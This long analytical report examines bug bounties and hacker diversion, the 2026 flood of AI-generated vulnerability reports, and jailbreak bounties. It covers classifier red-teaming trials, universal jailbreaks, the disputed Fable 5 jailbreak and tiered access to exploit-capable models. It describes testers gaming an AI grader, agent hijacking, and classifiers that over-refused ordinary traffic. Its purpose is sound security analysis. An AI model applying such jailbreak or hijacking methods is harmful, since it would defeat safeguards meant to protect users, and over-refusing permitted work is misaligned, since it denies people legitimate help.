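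In a 2019 HackerOne survey of bug bounty hunters, about 40 percent said they took part to learn and build a career in security, 14 percent for the money and 13 percent for fun. This fits the idea that money isn't their only motive, though Wachs warns that the sample wasn't representative. A career is also a way of earning money later, so the first two motives partly overlap.

Most bug bounty participants earn nothing. Zrahia and colleagues find that 31,754 people submitted at least one report on Bugcrowd between 2012 and mid-2021, and only 17.5 percent of them ever received money. The top 100 earned 44 percent of all rewards. About 26,000 people practised looking for flaws without earning any money from the platform. Some wanted only recognition, and many programmes don't pay at all. But if bounties have a growth effect, the place to look for it is among these unpaid participants, who acquired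 some skill. None of the platform studies followed them afterwards.

### Competition between programmes

A firm that opens a bounty usually receives a rush of reports at first. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that discoveries decline roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. By week 32, a programme following this curve would receive about a quarter as many valid reports as in its first week. Rewards rise as flaws become harder to find, but not by enough to make up for the lower chance of finding one. Hunters therefore have good reason to move to newer programmes, and the study found that they do, at the expense of older ones.

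Sridhar and Ng dispute part of this. They argue that firms may open programmes when existing ones are doing well, which would distort a simple comparison, and they find no statistically significant effect of new programmes on reports to others. But their estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect. Taken at face value, it implies that ten new programmes in a month could leave a typical programme with anywhere from about 2.2 fewer reports to about 0.9 more, and a typical programme receives only four.

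If hunters move between programmes, a firm's early rush of reports may come largely from law-abiding hunters who would otherwise have been testing another firm's products. This would make the first firm safer and might make the other slightly less safe, without reducing the number of attackers.

### Has anyone seen an attacker change sides?

Zhou and Hui's model predicts "attack diversion", but none of these studies documents an attacker switching to a bounty. The platforms' data begin with a person's first report, so they give no evidence of what that person did before or might have done instead.

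The closest thing to statistical evidence is a difference between industries. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, has suggested that hackers report flaws where a bounty pays better than crime. A stolen social media password sells for little, for example, while access to a bank account is worth a lot. If he is right, banks should receive fewer reports. In Sridhar and Ng's main model, financial companies do receive 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in the comparison industries, and retailers 1.4 fewer.

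This is weak evidence that hackers weigh crime against reporting, because banks spend heavily on security and may have fewer flaws to find. The paper is also inconsistent about the strength of the result. According to its abstract, the industry differences aren't significant at the 5 percent level, but its main table marks the finance difference as significant at the 1 percent level. If hackers are holding back flaws in banks, the bounties at those banks are failing to divert those hackers.

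Some hackers have moved from crime to bounties. Tommy DeVoss, for example, went to prison for hacking when he was young and later earned more than a million dollars on HackerOne. But his convictions came years before his career in bounties, so bounties can't explain why he first stopped. The interviews described earlier are better evidence that some people are undecided, but they don't show how many of them bounties have won over.

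A better study could follow people who sell exploits on a criminal forum and compare those who specialise in products that gain a bounty with those who specialise in products that don't. Fewer listings from the first group would be encouraging, though those sellers might have moved to private channels. Until someone does this, a firm should expect a bounty to bring more lawful testing but not rely on it to divert attackers.

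### Steering young offenders

Police schemes for young hackers work with people who are offending or close to it, so they are a more direct test of diversion. But most schemes combine a warning with an offer of lawful activities, and the two could have very different effects.

The best evidence concerns the warning. *Booting the Booters* (2019), by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, studied booters, which are websites that charge a few tens of dollars a month to knock targets offline. Customers need no skill, and many are teenagers who want to disrupt an opponent in an online game. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people in Britain who searched for these services that such attacks were illegal.

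Collier and colleagues measured attacks with decoy servers that attackers mistake for real ones they can exploit, so the data didn't depend on what offenders admitted or how hard the police looked. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets continued to rise. The comparison is limited because it has only one treated country and the decoys show where the victims are, not the attackers. But attackers often target people near them, and the change in Britain coincided with the campaign. This is decent evidence that a cheap warning, shown to people as they look for an attack tool, can slow the growth of an offence.

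The same study found no consistent effect from well-publicised court cases. A large police operation in December 2018, which closed booter websites and led to arrests, reduced attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. None of these measures gave anyone a lawful way to use their skills, and most booter customers had few technical skills to redirect.

Later work in the Netherlands tried to refine the adverts. Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon compared different wordings in *Alerting Consciences to Reduce Cybercrime* (2022). Engagement with an advert is useful for choosing its text, but someone can click on a warning and still buy an attack. Moneva and Leukfeldt then compared attacks in countries with and without such campaigns. This is a better way to judge the warning, though it can't measure what a lawful alternative adds.

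Hack_Right, which Dutch police and prosecutors launched in 2018, is for young people caught committing a cyber offence, usually for the first time. Depending on the case, participants may make amends to the victim, learn about the law and ethics of hacking, practise legal ways of using the same skills, and work with a coach from the security industry. A qualitative evaluation by Schiks, van 't Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt examined how officials and companies put the scheme into practice. There were few participants, and they had already been arrested, which might itself have ended their offending. Like the follow-up of Britain's Cyber Prevent scheme, this evaluation can't establish what the lawful activities contributed.

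A trial could separate the two effects by giving every young person the warning and randomly offering half of them the courses, competitions and mentoring. Proven offences would be a poor outcome measure because they are so rare. A trial would need nearly 8,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from Cyber Prevent's 0.6 percent to 0.3 percent. Confidential surveys would record more offences, though participants might conceal some. Without such a trial, police have better grounds for funding warnings than for expecting lawful hacking to replace crime. The courses might still be worth their cost as training.

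### When the lawful role is a cover

In late 2016 two hackers used stolen login details to copy data about 57 million Uber riders and drivers, then demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme, which normally paid no more than $10,000. It also had them sign agreements that falsely stated they hadn't taken any data. Joe Sullivan, then Uber's head of security, was convicted in 2022 of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

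This was extortion masquerading as a lawful report, but the victim did at least as much as the offenders to disguise it. Anyone measuring success by bounty payments would have counted it as a large one. The payment didn't reform the hackers, who also tried to extort money from Lynda.com, a training website owned by LinkedIn, at about the same time. Both pleaded guilty in 2019.

An operator can guard against this with rules that are easy to check. Hunters should report a flaw before discussing money, and should stop once they have proven it, without copying other people's data. Any payment far above the published maximum should need approval from someone outside the security team, because that team has the most to gain from hiding a breach.

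Security professionals have also committed crimes themselves. Williams worked for a company that develops exploits for Western governments and used his access to copy its work. In December 2025, Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin pleaded guilty to a conspiracy involving ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Goldberg had managed responses to cyberattacks at the security firm Sygnia, and Martin had worked at DigitalMint, negotiating with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. In 2023, they and an accomplice used a gang's software to extort about $1.2 million from a medical device company and to attack several other American firms.

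These cases show that a lawful career, a good salary and an employer's vetting don't always prevent misuse. They don't show how often misuse happens, because there is no count of undetected offenders or of professionals with similar opportunities. Nor do they show that lawful work caused the crimes. Goldberg and Martin might have turned to crime in any profession, although their work had taught them how victims respond to extortion.

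The cases are also weak evidence about bounties. Williams didn't learn his trade by hunting bounties, and he stole finished tools rather than finding flaws himself. His crime is closer to leakage from a supplier than to a growth effect among newcomers. It supports restricting and recording access to dangerous tools more than it supports refusing to pay outsiders for reports.

### The flood of reports in 2026

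AI now lets people with little expertise take part in bug bounties. They can ask a model to search software for flaws and write a convincing report, whether or not the reported flaw exists. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of both vulnerability discovery and exploitation.

In March 2026, Google warned of a massive surge in AI-generated reports, some describing imaginary bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). On 1 October, it stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty, which covers software such as the programming language Go. Google said that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). During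 the pause, Google still accepts reports about the open-source supply chain and runs its other bounties. It plans an update in early 2027.

Other programmes had already closed. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund supported by software companies, had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80 percent of it for discoveries and 20 percent for repairs. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne as explaining that AI had upset the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. According to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*, the closure also ended rewards at projects that relied on the fund, including Node.js, which is widely used to run websites.

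The most informative case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on phones, cars and televisions. Its maintainers tried asking bug reporters to declare their use of AI, banning offenders and shaming them publicly. According to LWN, people soon stopped declaring it, and anyone banned could open a new account. The project stopped offering a bounty at the end of January 2026.

Reports fell at first, but some worthless AI submissions still arrived, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, then saw a sharp change in March. He writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk reports had stopped being a problem and that both volume and quality had risen. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, about twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, according to his post *The pressure* (2026). It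 had twelve confirmed flaws waiting for its next release, a record for the project.

Valid reports increased after the bounty ended. AI tools were improving in the same months and the project changed its reporting system twice, so the increase doesn't show that rewards are useless. It shows that many people will look for flaws and report them without pay when the work becomes easy enough. Those people are lawful users, so their reports are not evidence that bounties divert attackers. It is also unclear whether ending the bounty stopped the junk reports. If money had been their only cause, they should have largely stopped in February rather than March.

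OpenAI, by contrast, raised its rewards in November 2026, more than quadrupling, on average, the midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws. These rewards cover ordinary security flaws, not jailbreaks. The highest base reward stayed at $100,000. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) had announced the increase to that level, from $20,000, in March 2025. If Sridhar and Ng's elasticity still applied, a fourfold increase would bring in only about 15 to 32 percent more valid reports. But that elasticity predates current AI tools, and OpenAI may care more about attracting better hunters than more of them.

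Google and OpenAI don't necessarily disagree. OpenAI pays for flaws in its own products and has engineers who use its models to reproduce flaws and test repairs. Google's paused programme also depended on open-source maintainers to review reports. Higher rewards could add to the backlog of a team that already can't keep up with the reports it receives.

### What a flood does to repairs and diversion

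A bounty can attract more valid reports and still lead to fewer repairs. As an invented example, suppose a team can assess 100 reports a month and receives 100, of which 25 describe real flaws. AI tools then increase the total to 400 a month, of which 40 are real. If the team works through them in order of arrival, it will reach only about ten real flaws a month, down from 25. The queue also grows by 300 a month, so after six months a new report has 1,800 ahead of it, which would take the team a year and a half to assess.

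Better reports don't solve the problem if the team can't fix the flaws fast enough. Stenberg spends almost all his days checking reports, writing fixes and preparing public warnings. In *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* (2026), he says that very few reporters contribute a fix, and that in his informal poll more than twenty other open-source projects described a similar rise in decent reports. In July 2026 curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports, except from customers with support contracts, so that its maintainers could rest.

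Since late October, curl has also asked people to report flaws in public if they are of low or medium severity, so that others can help assess and fix them. Attackers can read those reports before the fix reaches users. That is a reasonable risk for an overwhelmed team to take, but it gives up some of the protection that private reporting was meant to provide.

A flood of reports also makes reporting less attractive to an undecided hacker. Suppose a firm pays $1,000 for a valid report, but only to the first person who submits it. If the chance of being first falls from 80 to 40 percent because many people are running similar tools, the average reward falls from $800 to $400. The firm could double the reward to compensate, but the hacker would still have to wait longer for an answer, and a criminal buyer may pay sooner. If the programme closes, the firm no longer pays for reports.

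The same tools can make a flaw less valuable to a criminal buyer, because if many people can find it, someone may report it before the buyer has used it. Slow repairs raise its value by giving the buyer more time. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so it isn't clear whether the flood of 2026 has pushed undecided hackers towards crime or merely left them with less to sell.

Some responses protect hunters' pay better than others. OpenAI now pays a higher multiple for high-quality reports, since a reliable demonstration of a flaw helps its engineers fix it. It has also introduced a five-tier loyalty scheme with larger bonuses at the higher tiers. Both changes should reward careful hunters, but the loyalty scheme favours established hunters over undecided newcomers, who start at the bottom. Google has directed hunters to a separate programme that pays for security improvements to its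 open-source projects. That funds the stage where protection is now delayed, although it requires a different skill from the one a hacker would otherwise sell.

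## Running and judging a jailbreak bounty

A jailbreak bounty follows the same steps as a bug bounty, but most of them are harder. A software flaw is in a specific part of the code, and engineers can usually tell when they have fixed it. With a jailbreak, the operator must first decide which outputs are bad enough to pay for, and a fix may also block harmless work.

When the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI developers in July 2025, it listed only Anthropic as having a bounty for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI opened one that month. Most published results come from Anthropic's tests of its classifiers, which are separate AI models that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones.

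### Public or invited?

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty trial in which Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, chosen for their experience, free time and ethical judgement. About 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though the estimate could be off by thousands of hours. They submitted 113 reports and earned $95,000, but nobody found a universal jailbreak.

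In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long public jailbreak challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, one with a universal jailbreak, and they shared $55,000.

A public contest gathered nearly as many hours in a week as the invited group had in two months. Public contests can also find talented people whom no selection panel would look for. The best performer on the original Arena, a public contest site run by the security company Gray Swan, was a lawyer from Melbourne (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

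Invitations let the operator vet people and answer them quickly, which is the reason Anthropic (2025) gave for keeping its next bounty closed. But screening doesn't guarantee that people use the access as intended. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, counted a participant's queries only if the classifiers had blocked more than 5 percent of them, because some participants might have been using the programme for other purposes. Some may simply have wanted to use the model for free.

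An invitation-only bounty is the better default for questions about weapons once a model is capable enough to help with them. A short public contest makes more sense when the model is weaker or the questions are harmless.

### Which model and which questions?

An operator with the money should test a model before release and also test the finished service. Testing before release gives the developer time to fix the model before anyone can do harm. The bounty that Anthropic opened in May 2025 covered classifiers it hadn't yet deployed. Testing the finished service catches other mistakes. In the first trial, one apparent universal jailbreak came from an error in how Anthropic had connected the classifier to the model.

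The choice of questions can decide the result. In the same trial, only four reports contained a reasonably detailed answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest. Sharma and colleagues recommend questions that a real attacker would need answered. Cunningham and colleagues later replaced four of their eight questions and gave testers the old ones for practice. That improved the submissions but made the results harder to compare with earlier rounds.

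OpenAI avoids some of these problems by excluding jailbreaks from its public Safety Bug Bounty. The programme, which OpenAI (2026) announced in March, covers flaws such as planted text that hijacks a user's AI agent (a model that carries out tasks, for example in a web browser). The hijack must work at least half the time. These flaws suit an open programme because they have an identifiable victim and often a definite fix. OpenAI handles dangerous biology in private programmes.

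### What counts as universal?

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that reliably gets detailed, harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a subject. They focus on these because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't fill in missing steps or spot wrong answers.

In an illustrative model, Sharma and colleagues use a 60 percent chance that an attacker gets a full answer to each step of a project. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting full answers to all of them is about 8 percent for a five-step project and about 0.6 percent for a ten-step one. A narrow jailbreak may still help an expert, who could do without some of the answers.

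Operators apply this idea differently. OpenAI asks for a single prompt that gets the model to answer every question from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set ten questions, and its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set five. Anthropic pays for partial success on a sliding scale. In its later rounds, it moved money from narrow jailbreaks to broad ones and added a bonus for especially detailed answers.

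Paying for partial success brings in reports of weaknesses that someone else could combine, and it keeps testers interested. Paying only for a universal jailbreak gives a clearer headline result, but "no universal jailbreak" can describe anything from a model that answered none of the questions to one that answered nine out of ten.

### Price and secrecy

| Programme | Entry | Task | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
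| Anthropic, first trial | Invited | Ten questions on four kinds of weapon | Up to $15,000 per report |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Public | Eight questions on chemical weapons | $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Invited | Universal jailbreaks on the same four kinds of weapon | Up to $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, 2025 | Invited | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak |
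| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Invited | Five questions on biology | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI, continuing programme, July 2026 | Invited | Universal jailbreaks on biology | $50,000 |
| Gray Swan Arena, October 2026 | Public | Hijacking AI agents | $300,000 in total prizes |

The average pay is low, even though these rewards look generous. The first Anthropic trial paid about $20 per estimated hour of work, and the public contest paid about $15. Most people in the public contest earned nothing, so recognition presumably mattered to many of them, as it does to some bug hunters.

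Secrecy terms take away some of the recognition participants could otherwise get from a bounty. OpenAI's biology bounties began in July 2025 as short campaigns, and OpenAI (2025) required a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A year later, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a continuing private programme, doubled the reward and kept the agreement.

Developers have good reason to keep a jailbreak method secret, because it works until they fix it and may work on other companies' models for longer. They have much less reason to keep the results secret. OpenAI didn't say in its July announcement whether anyone had won the earlier $25,000, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards had held or why the reward went up. Anthropic named the winners of its 2025 contest and published its hours, payouts and failures, which gave the testers credit and gave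 outsiders results they could check.

### Legal protection for testers

Someone who tests a model without an invitation may be breaking the developer's terms of service, and they risk being sued or losing their account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) therefore proposes that developers make two promises. (Red teaming means attacking a system to test it.) A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research from legal action by the company, provided the researcher followed established rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect the researcher's account from suspension.

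The proposal's most contentious condition is that the company shouldn't be the only judge of good faith, as Anthropic and Meta then were under their own policies. Testers have little protection if a company can decide afterwards that an embarrassing finding was made in bad faith. But an attacker whose account is flagged can also claim to have been doing research. Zhou and Hui's remedy for ordinary bounties, protecting only testers who identify themselves, would work here too. The developer could register an account for testing before the work starts, and an outside body could hear disputes.

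Testers who use their own AI agents can also do damage by accident. Gray Swan requires a human to direct every agent in its contests and bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves. A promise of legal protection should carry a similar condition.

### Grading

A grader has to decide whether an answer would really help someone make a weapon, preferably without asking a weapons expert to read thousands of submissions. Anthropic's method has four steps:

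1. A model without safeguards answers each question.
2. Another model turns those answers into a list of the key points.
3. An AI grader checks how many of the points appear in the tester's answer.
4. The answer passes if it scores at least half as much as the unguarded model's answers.

In the first trial, the most successful testers mainly exploited the grading instead of defeating the classifiers. Nine reports passed on more than six of the ten questions when answers needed only half as much detail as the unguarded model gave. When Sharma and colleagues required the full amount, no report passed on more than five.

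The AI grader refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions in the public contest, and about 10 percent of those for one question. Anthropic calculates that rerunning the grader would have changed only 0.26 percent of all results. That is tolerable if a person checks every large award.

Grading also makes a bounty easier than a real attack in one respect, because testers learn quickly whether an answer was good, while an attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. But Anthropic's testers could collect their money for an answer with half the detail, so they had little reason to push further.

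### Repair and retesting

Developers fix jailbreaks mostly by retraining the classifiers, and they can always stop more attacks by refusing more requests. The system in Anthropic's first trial would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so its resistance to jailbreaks is poor evidence of how well a product people would want to use could resist them. Reports of bounty results should always include the refusal rate.

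The later versions do far better on this measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that the newest version refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. They also compare how often testers found a serious jailbreak, meaning one that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| Classifier version | Testers' queries | Serious jailbreaks | Per million queries |
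|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final version, January 2026 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks in the first row answered all eight questions, and so did one in the second row. The trend is encouraging, but the numbers are small. If the final version were no better than the first, testers would have found at most one serious jailbreak about 15 percent of the time. The three newer versions together look better than the old one, but the questions, rewards and guarded models also changed.

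A more serious caution is that expert testers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty may turn up nothing because it failed to attract the people who could have found a jailbreak, so an operator should also hire specialists.

### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which the company offered only to vetted organisations, but adds classifiers that pass risky requests to a weaker model. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. It also said Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one during brief initial testing.

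In the February 2025 contest, testers found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If testers find jailbreaks of that difficulty at a steady rate, a 1,000-hour test will find none about three times in four.

Within days, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced on X that Fable 5 was "liberated". According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that getting the model to continue after a refusal doesn't disable the separate classifiers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) said instead that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks, but offered no further evidence. Anthropic and Pliny both had reputations at stake, and the dispute was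 partly over what "jailbreak" means.

Separately, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic objected that the finding was narrow, and argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that recalling models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases. In later tests, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

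Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion had some outside support. Anthropic showed the research to Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she calls the behaviour routine defensive work, not a bypass. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, although most hadn't read the research.

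The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) describes this as a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. A new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

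Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the repair hurts defenders while attackers use other models. If weaker models can do the same work, the repair probably gave little protection. Anthropic can loosen a classifier later, and it has since let more harmless biology requests through to Fable 5.

The bounty was for universal jailbreaks, and none of these events involved a confirmed one. Its result was correct but didn't address the government's concern. Before launch, a developer should agree with regulators on which findings would justify a repair and which would justify a suspension.

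### How serious is a jailbreak?

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on the sum of four scores.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
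|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | It gives expert-level help, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter has kept it confidential | It is already public |

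If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it.

Severity therefore depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the same output scores zero. The Amazon finding would also score zero if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. But that score wouldn't be independent support for Anthropic's position, because the company drafted the scale after the dispute began.

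Comparing a jailbreak with what other tools offer is a reasonable way to decide what to fix first, since blocking something attackers can get elsewhere mostly sends them there. But it could also weaken everyone's standards. If two developers' models have the same weakness, each developer can cite the other's model as a reason not to fix its own. Capable open-weight models would lower severity scores across the industry without making anyone safer.

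On the discoverability axis, a jailbreak reported privately scores lower than the same method posted online. That is a fair description of the immediate danger, but a bounty that paid by severity level would pay testers less for reporting privately, so payment should depend on the other three axes.

### Do people report instead of publishing?

Many people who publish jailbreaks may never misuse a model themselves, but their readers might. Diverting one person from publishing a jailbreak to reporting it privately could therefore prevent many illicit acts, or none if the method was already circulating.

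Nobody seems to have measured whether jailbreak bounties reduce illicit misuse. The Fable 5 episode is discouraging, since a prominent jailbreaker went straight to social media. But it is weak evidence about what a better offer would do, because the bounty before launch was for universal jailbreaks, and the programme for reporting possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 opened only after the model returned.

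Secrecy terms probably matter a lot to this group. Imagine a jailbreaker who values public credit at $10,000 and has a 10 percent chance of winning a $25,000 bounty that forbids publication. The bounty is worth $2,500 to them on average, so they publish instead. Doubling the reward raises that to only $5,000, so they would still publish. Letting them announce their success after the flaw is fixed, without revealing the method, might preserve most of the credit with almost no downside for the developer.

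Since May 2025, Anthropic has also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks that people find on public forums, if they concern biological threats. These reports help it fix weaknesses even when the jailbreak's author would never cooperate. They could also give a rough measure of diversion. If private reporting were replacing publication, fewer working jailbreaks should appear in public for models with a bounty than for similar models without one. Better safeguards would also reduce the number, so an evaluator would have to compare models that are about equally hard to break.

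### Do contests train attackers?

The Arena is the clearest place to look for a growth effect. Its community has about 15,000 members, judging by its Discord channel. The October 2026 relaunch added beginner challenges, training certificates and a route into professional testing. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become "pretty competent" without years of experience. If one member in a thousand later misused the skill, that would be 15 people.

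However, the public Arena uses models with their safeguards on, inside simulated environments, and the winning methods help the sponsoring developers improve their defences. Fredrikson also says that attacking agents now takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, so fewer people are both able and willing to do it. A shortage of testers is a reason to train more, but the same training would also help attackers.

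Contests do recruit people. Some researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) said a competition first sparked their interest in the field. But interviews with researchers miss any newcomers who went on to illicit misuse.

Developers could use records they already hold to study whether a bounty reduces misuse. OpenAI requires applicants to have existing ChatGPT accounts, so it could compare those it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected and see which group later made more dangerous requests from their ordinary accounts. Better still, it could accept borderline applicants at random. Reviewers would have to separate research from misuse, and the study would miss anyone who moved to another company's model or an open-weight one.

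### Stronger safeguards or less misuse?

The best evidence that bounties strengthen safeguards comes from Anthropic's series of trials, in which testers exposed weaknesses and later versions resisted jailbreaks better while refusing fewer requests. Even these trials don't isolate the bounty's contribution, because Anthropic's own staff, government testers and outside firms were also looking for jailbreaks.

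None of this measures misuse. A lower discovery rate among paid testers means the same effort finds fewer jailbreaks, but attackers could respond by trying harder, giving up or switching models. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a review of recent Fable 5 usage had found no case of someone getting past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. That is mildly reassuring, but a jailbreak good enough to get past the classifiers may also go undetected in the review.

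Anthropic now keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, so each time a tester reports a new jailbreak, the company could search the stored conversations for earlier uses of it. The number of earlier uses by outsiders would indicate whether the bounty was finding jailbreaks before attackers did. If Anthropic published these counts over a year or two, they would be more informative about misuse than the number of hours without a universal jailbreak.

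## Setting up tiered access to a dangerous AI capability

Tiered access, unlike a jailbreak bounty, removes some of a model's safeguards for users the developer has vetted. The largest schemes concern cybersecurity, where the same skill can be used to repair a flaw or exploit it. In 2022, before these models existed, the researcher Toby Shevlane proposed the idea as "structured access", in which a developer keeps a model on its own servers and controls what each user can do with it.

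### The steps

A developer who wants to offer tiered access has to:

1. Sort uses into prohibited, dual-use and benign. Ransomware has almost no honest use, so no tier should allow it. Honest testers write exploits to prove that a flaw is real, so exploits are dual-use. Patching a known flaw is benign.
2. Choose what the public model blocks. Blocking all dual-use work is the safest choice, but it interrupts many honest users.
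3. Define tiers by the work each one allows, so that most applicants need only the lowest.
4. Verify who applicants are and what they want to do.
5. Bind users to security rules, so that a stolen password doesn't give someone else the model.
6. Keep logs and watch them for misuse.
7. Review each user's access, and withdraw it from anyone who breaks the rules.

Sorting is hard because a request seldom reveals its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone asking a model to find flaws in their code, who could be planning to fix the flaws or to exploit them. For dual-use work the developer therefore has to judge the person rather than the request, and most of the protection depends on the fourth step.

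Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026), van de Meer reports that Claude Opus 5.5 stopped its answer during a coding session and a weaker model took over. He applied for verified access, proved his identity and had the restriction lifted the same day.

### What the schemes can achieve by design

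Tiered access lets defenders do work that the public model would refuse, and it lets the developer identify them. Neither effect reduces the number of attackers. A committed attacker has little reason to apply to a scheme that requires a passport and stores conversations when they can use an open-weight model without either. These schemes aren't meant to admit such attackers. In the formula for illicit acts given earlier, diversion (d) is close to zero for this group, and the operator's job is to keep misuse per account (k) low.

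Tiered access may still change the behaviour of some undecided people. For example, a researcher who would otherwise jailbreak the public model to finish a job can apply for access instead. If many do, a larger share of the requests the public model blocks should come from people with bad intentions, which would make monitoring easier.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began by giving a small group of organisations that it chose access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. The programme, Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026 and included 11 outside launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including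 one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

The model was also good at attacking flaws that vendors had already patched. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview the patches for 21 flaws in the core of Windows. The model used 18 of the flaws to crash the system and built eight working exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. An attacker with this model could therefore attack many organisations before they installed the patch.

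By June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate programme for vetted security teams.

### What Glasswing has found and fixed

Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of them have a high or critical rating so far. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey. That estimate could be too high if the partners with the most to report were the most likely to answer.

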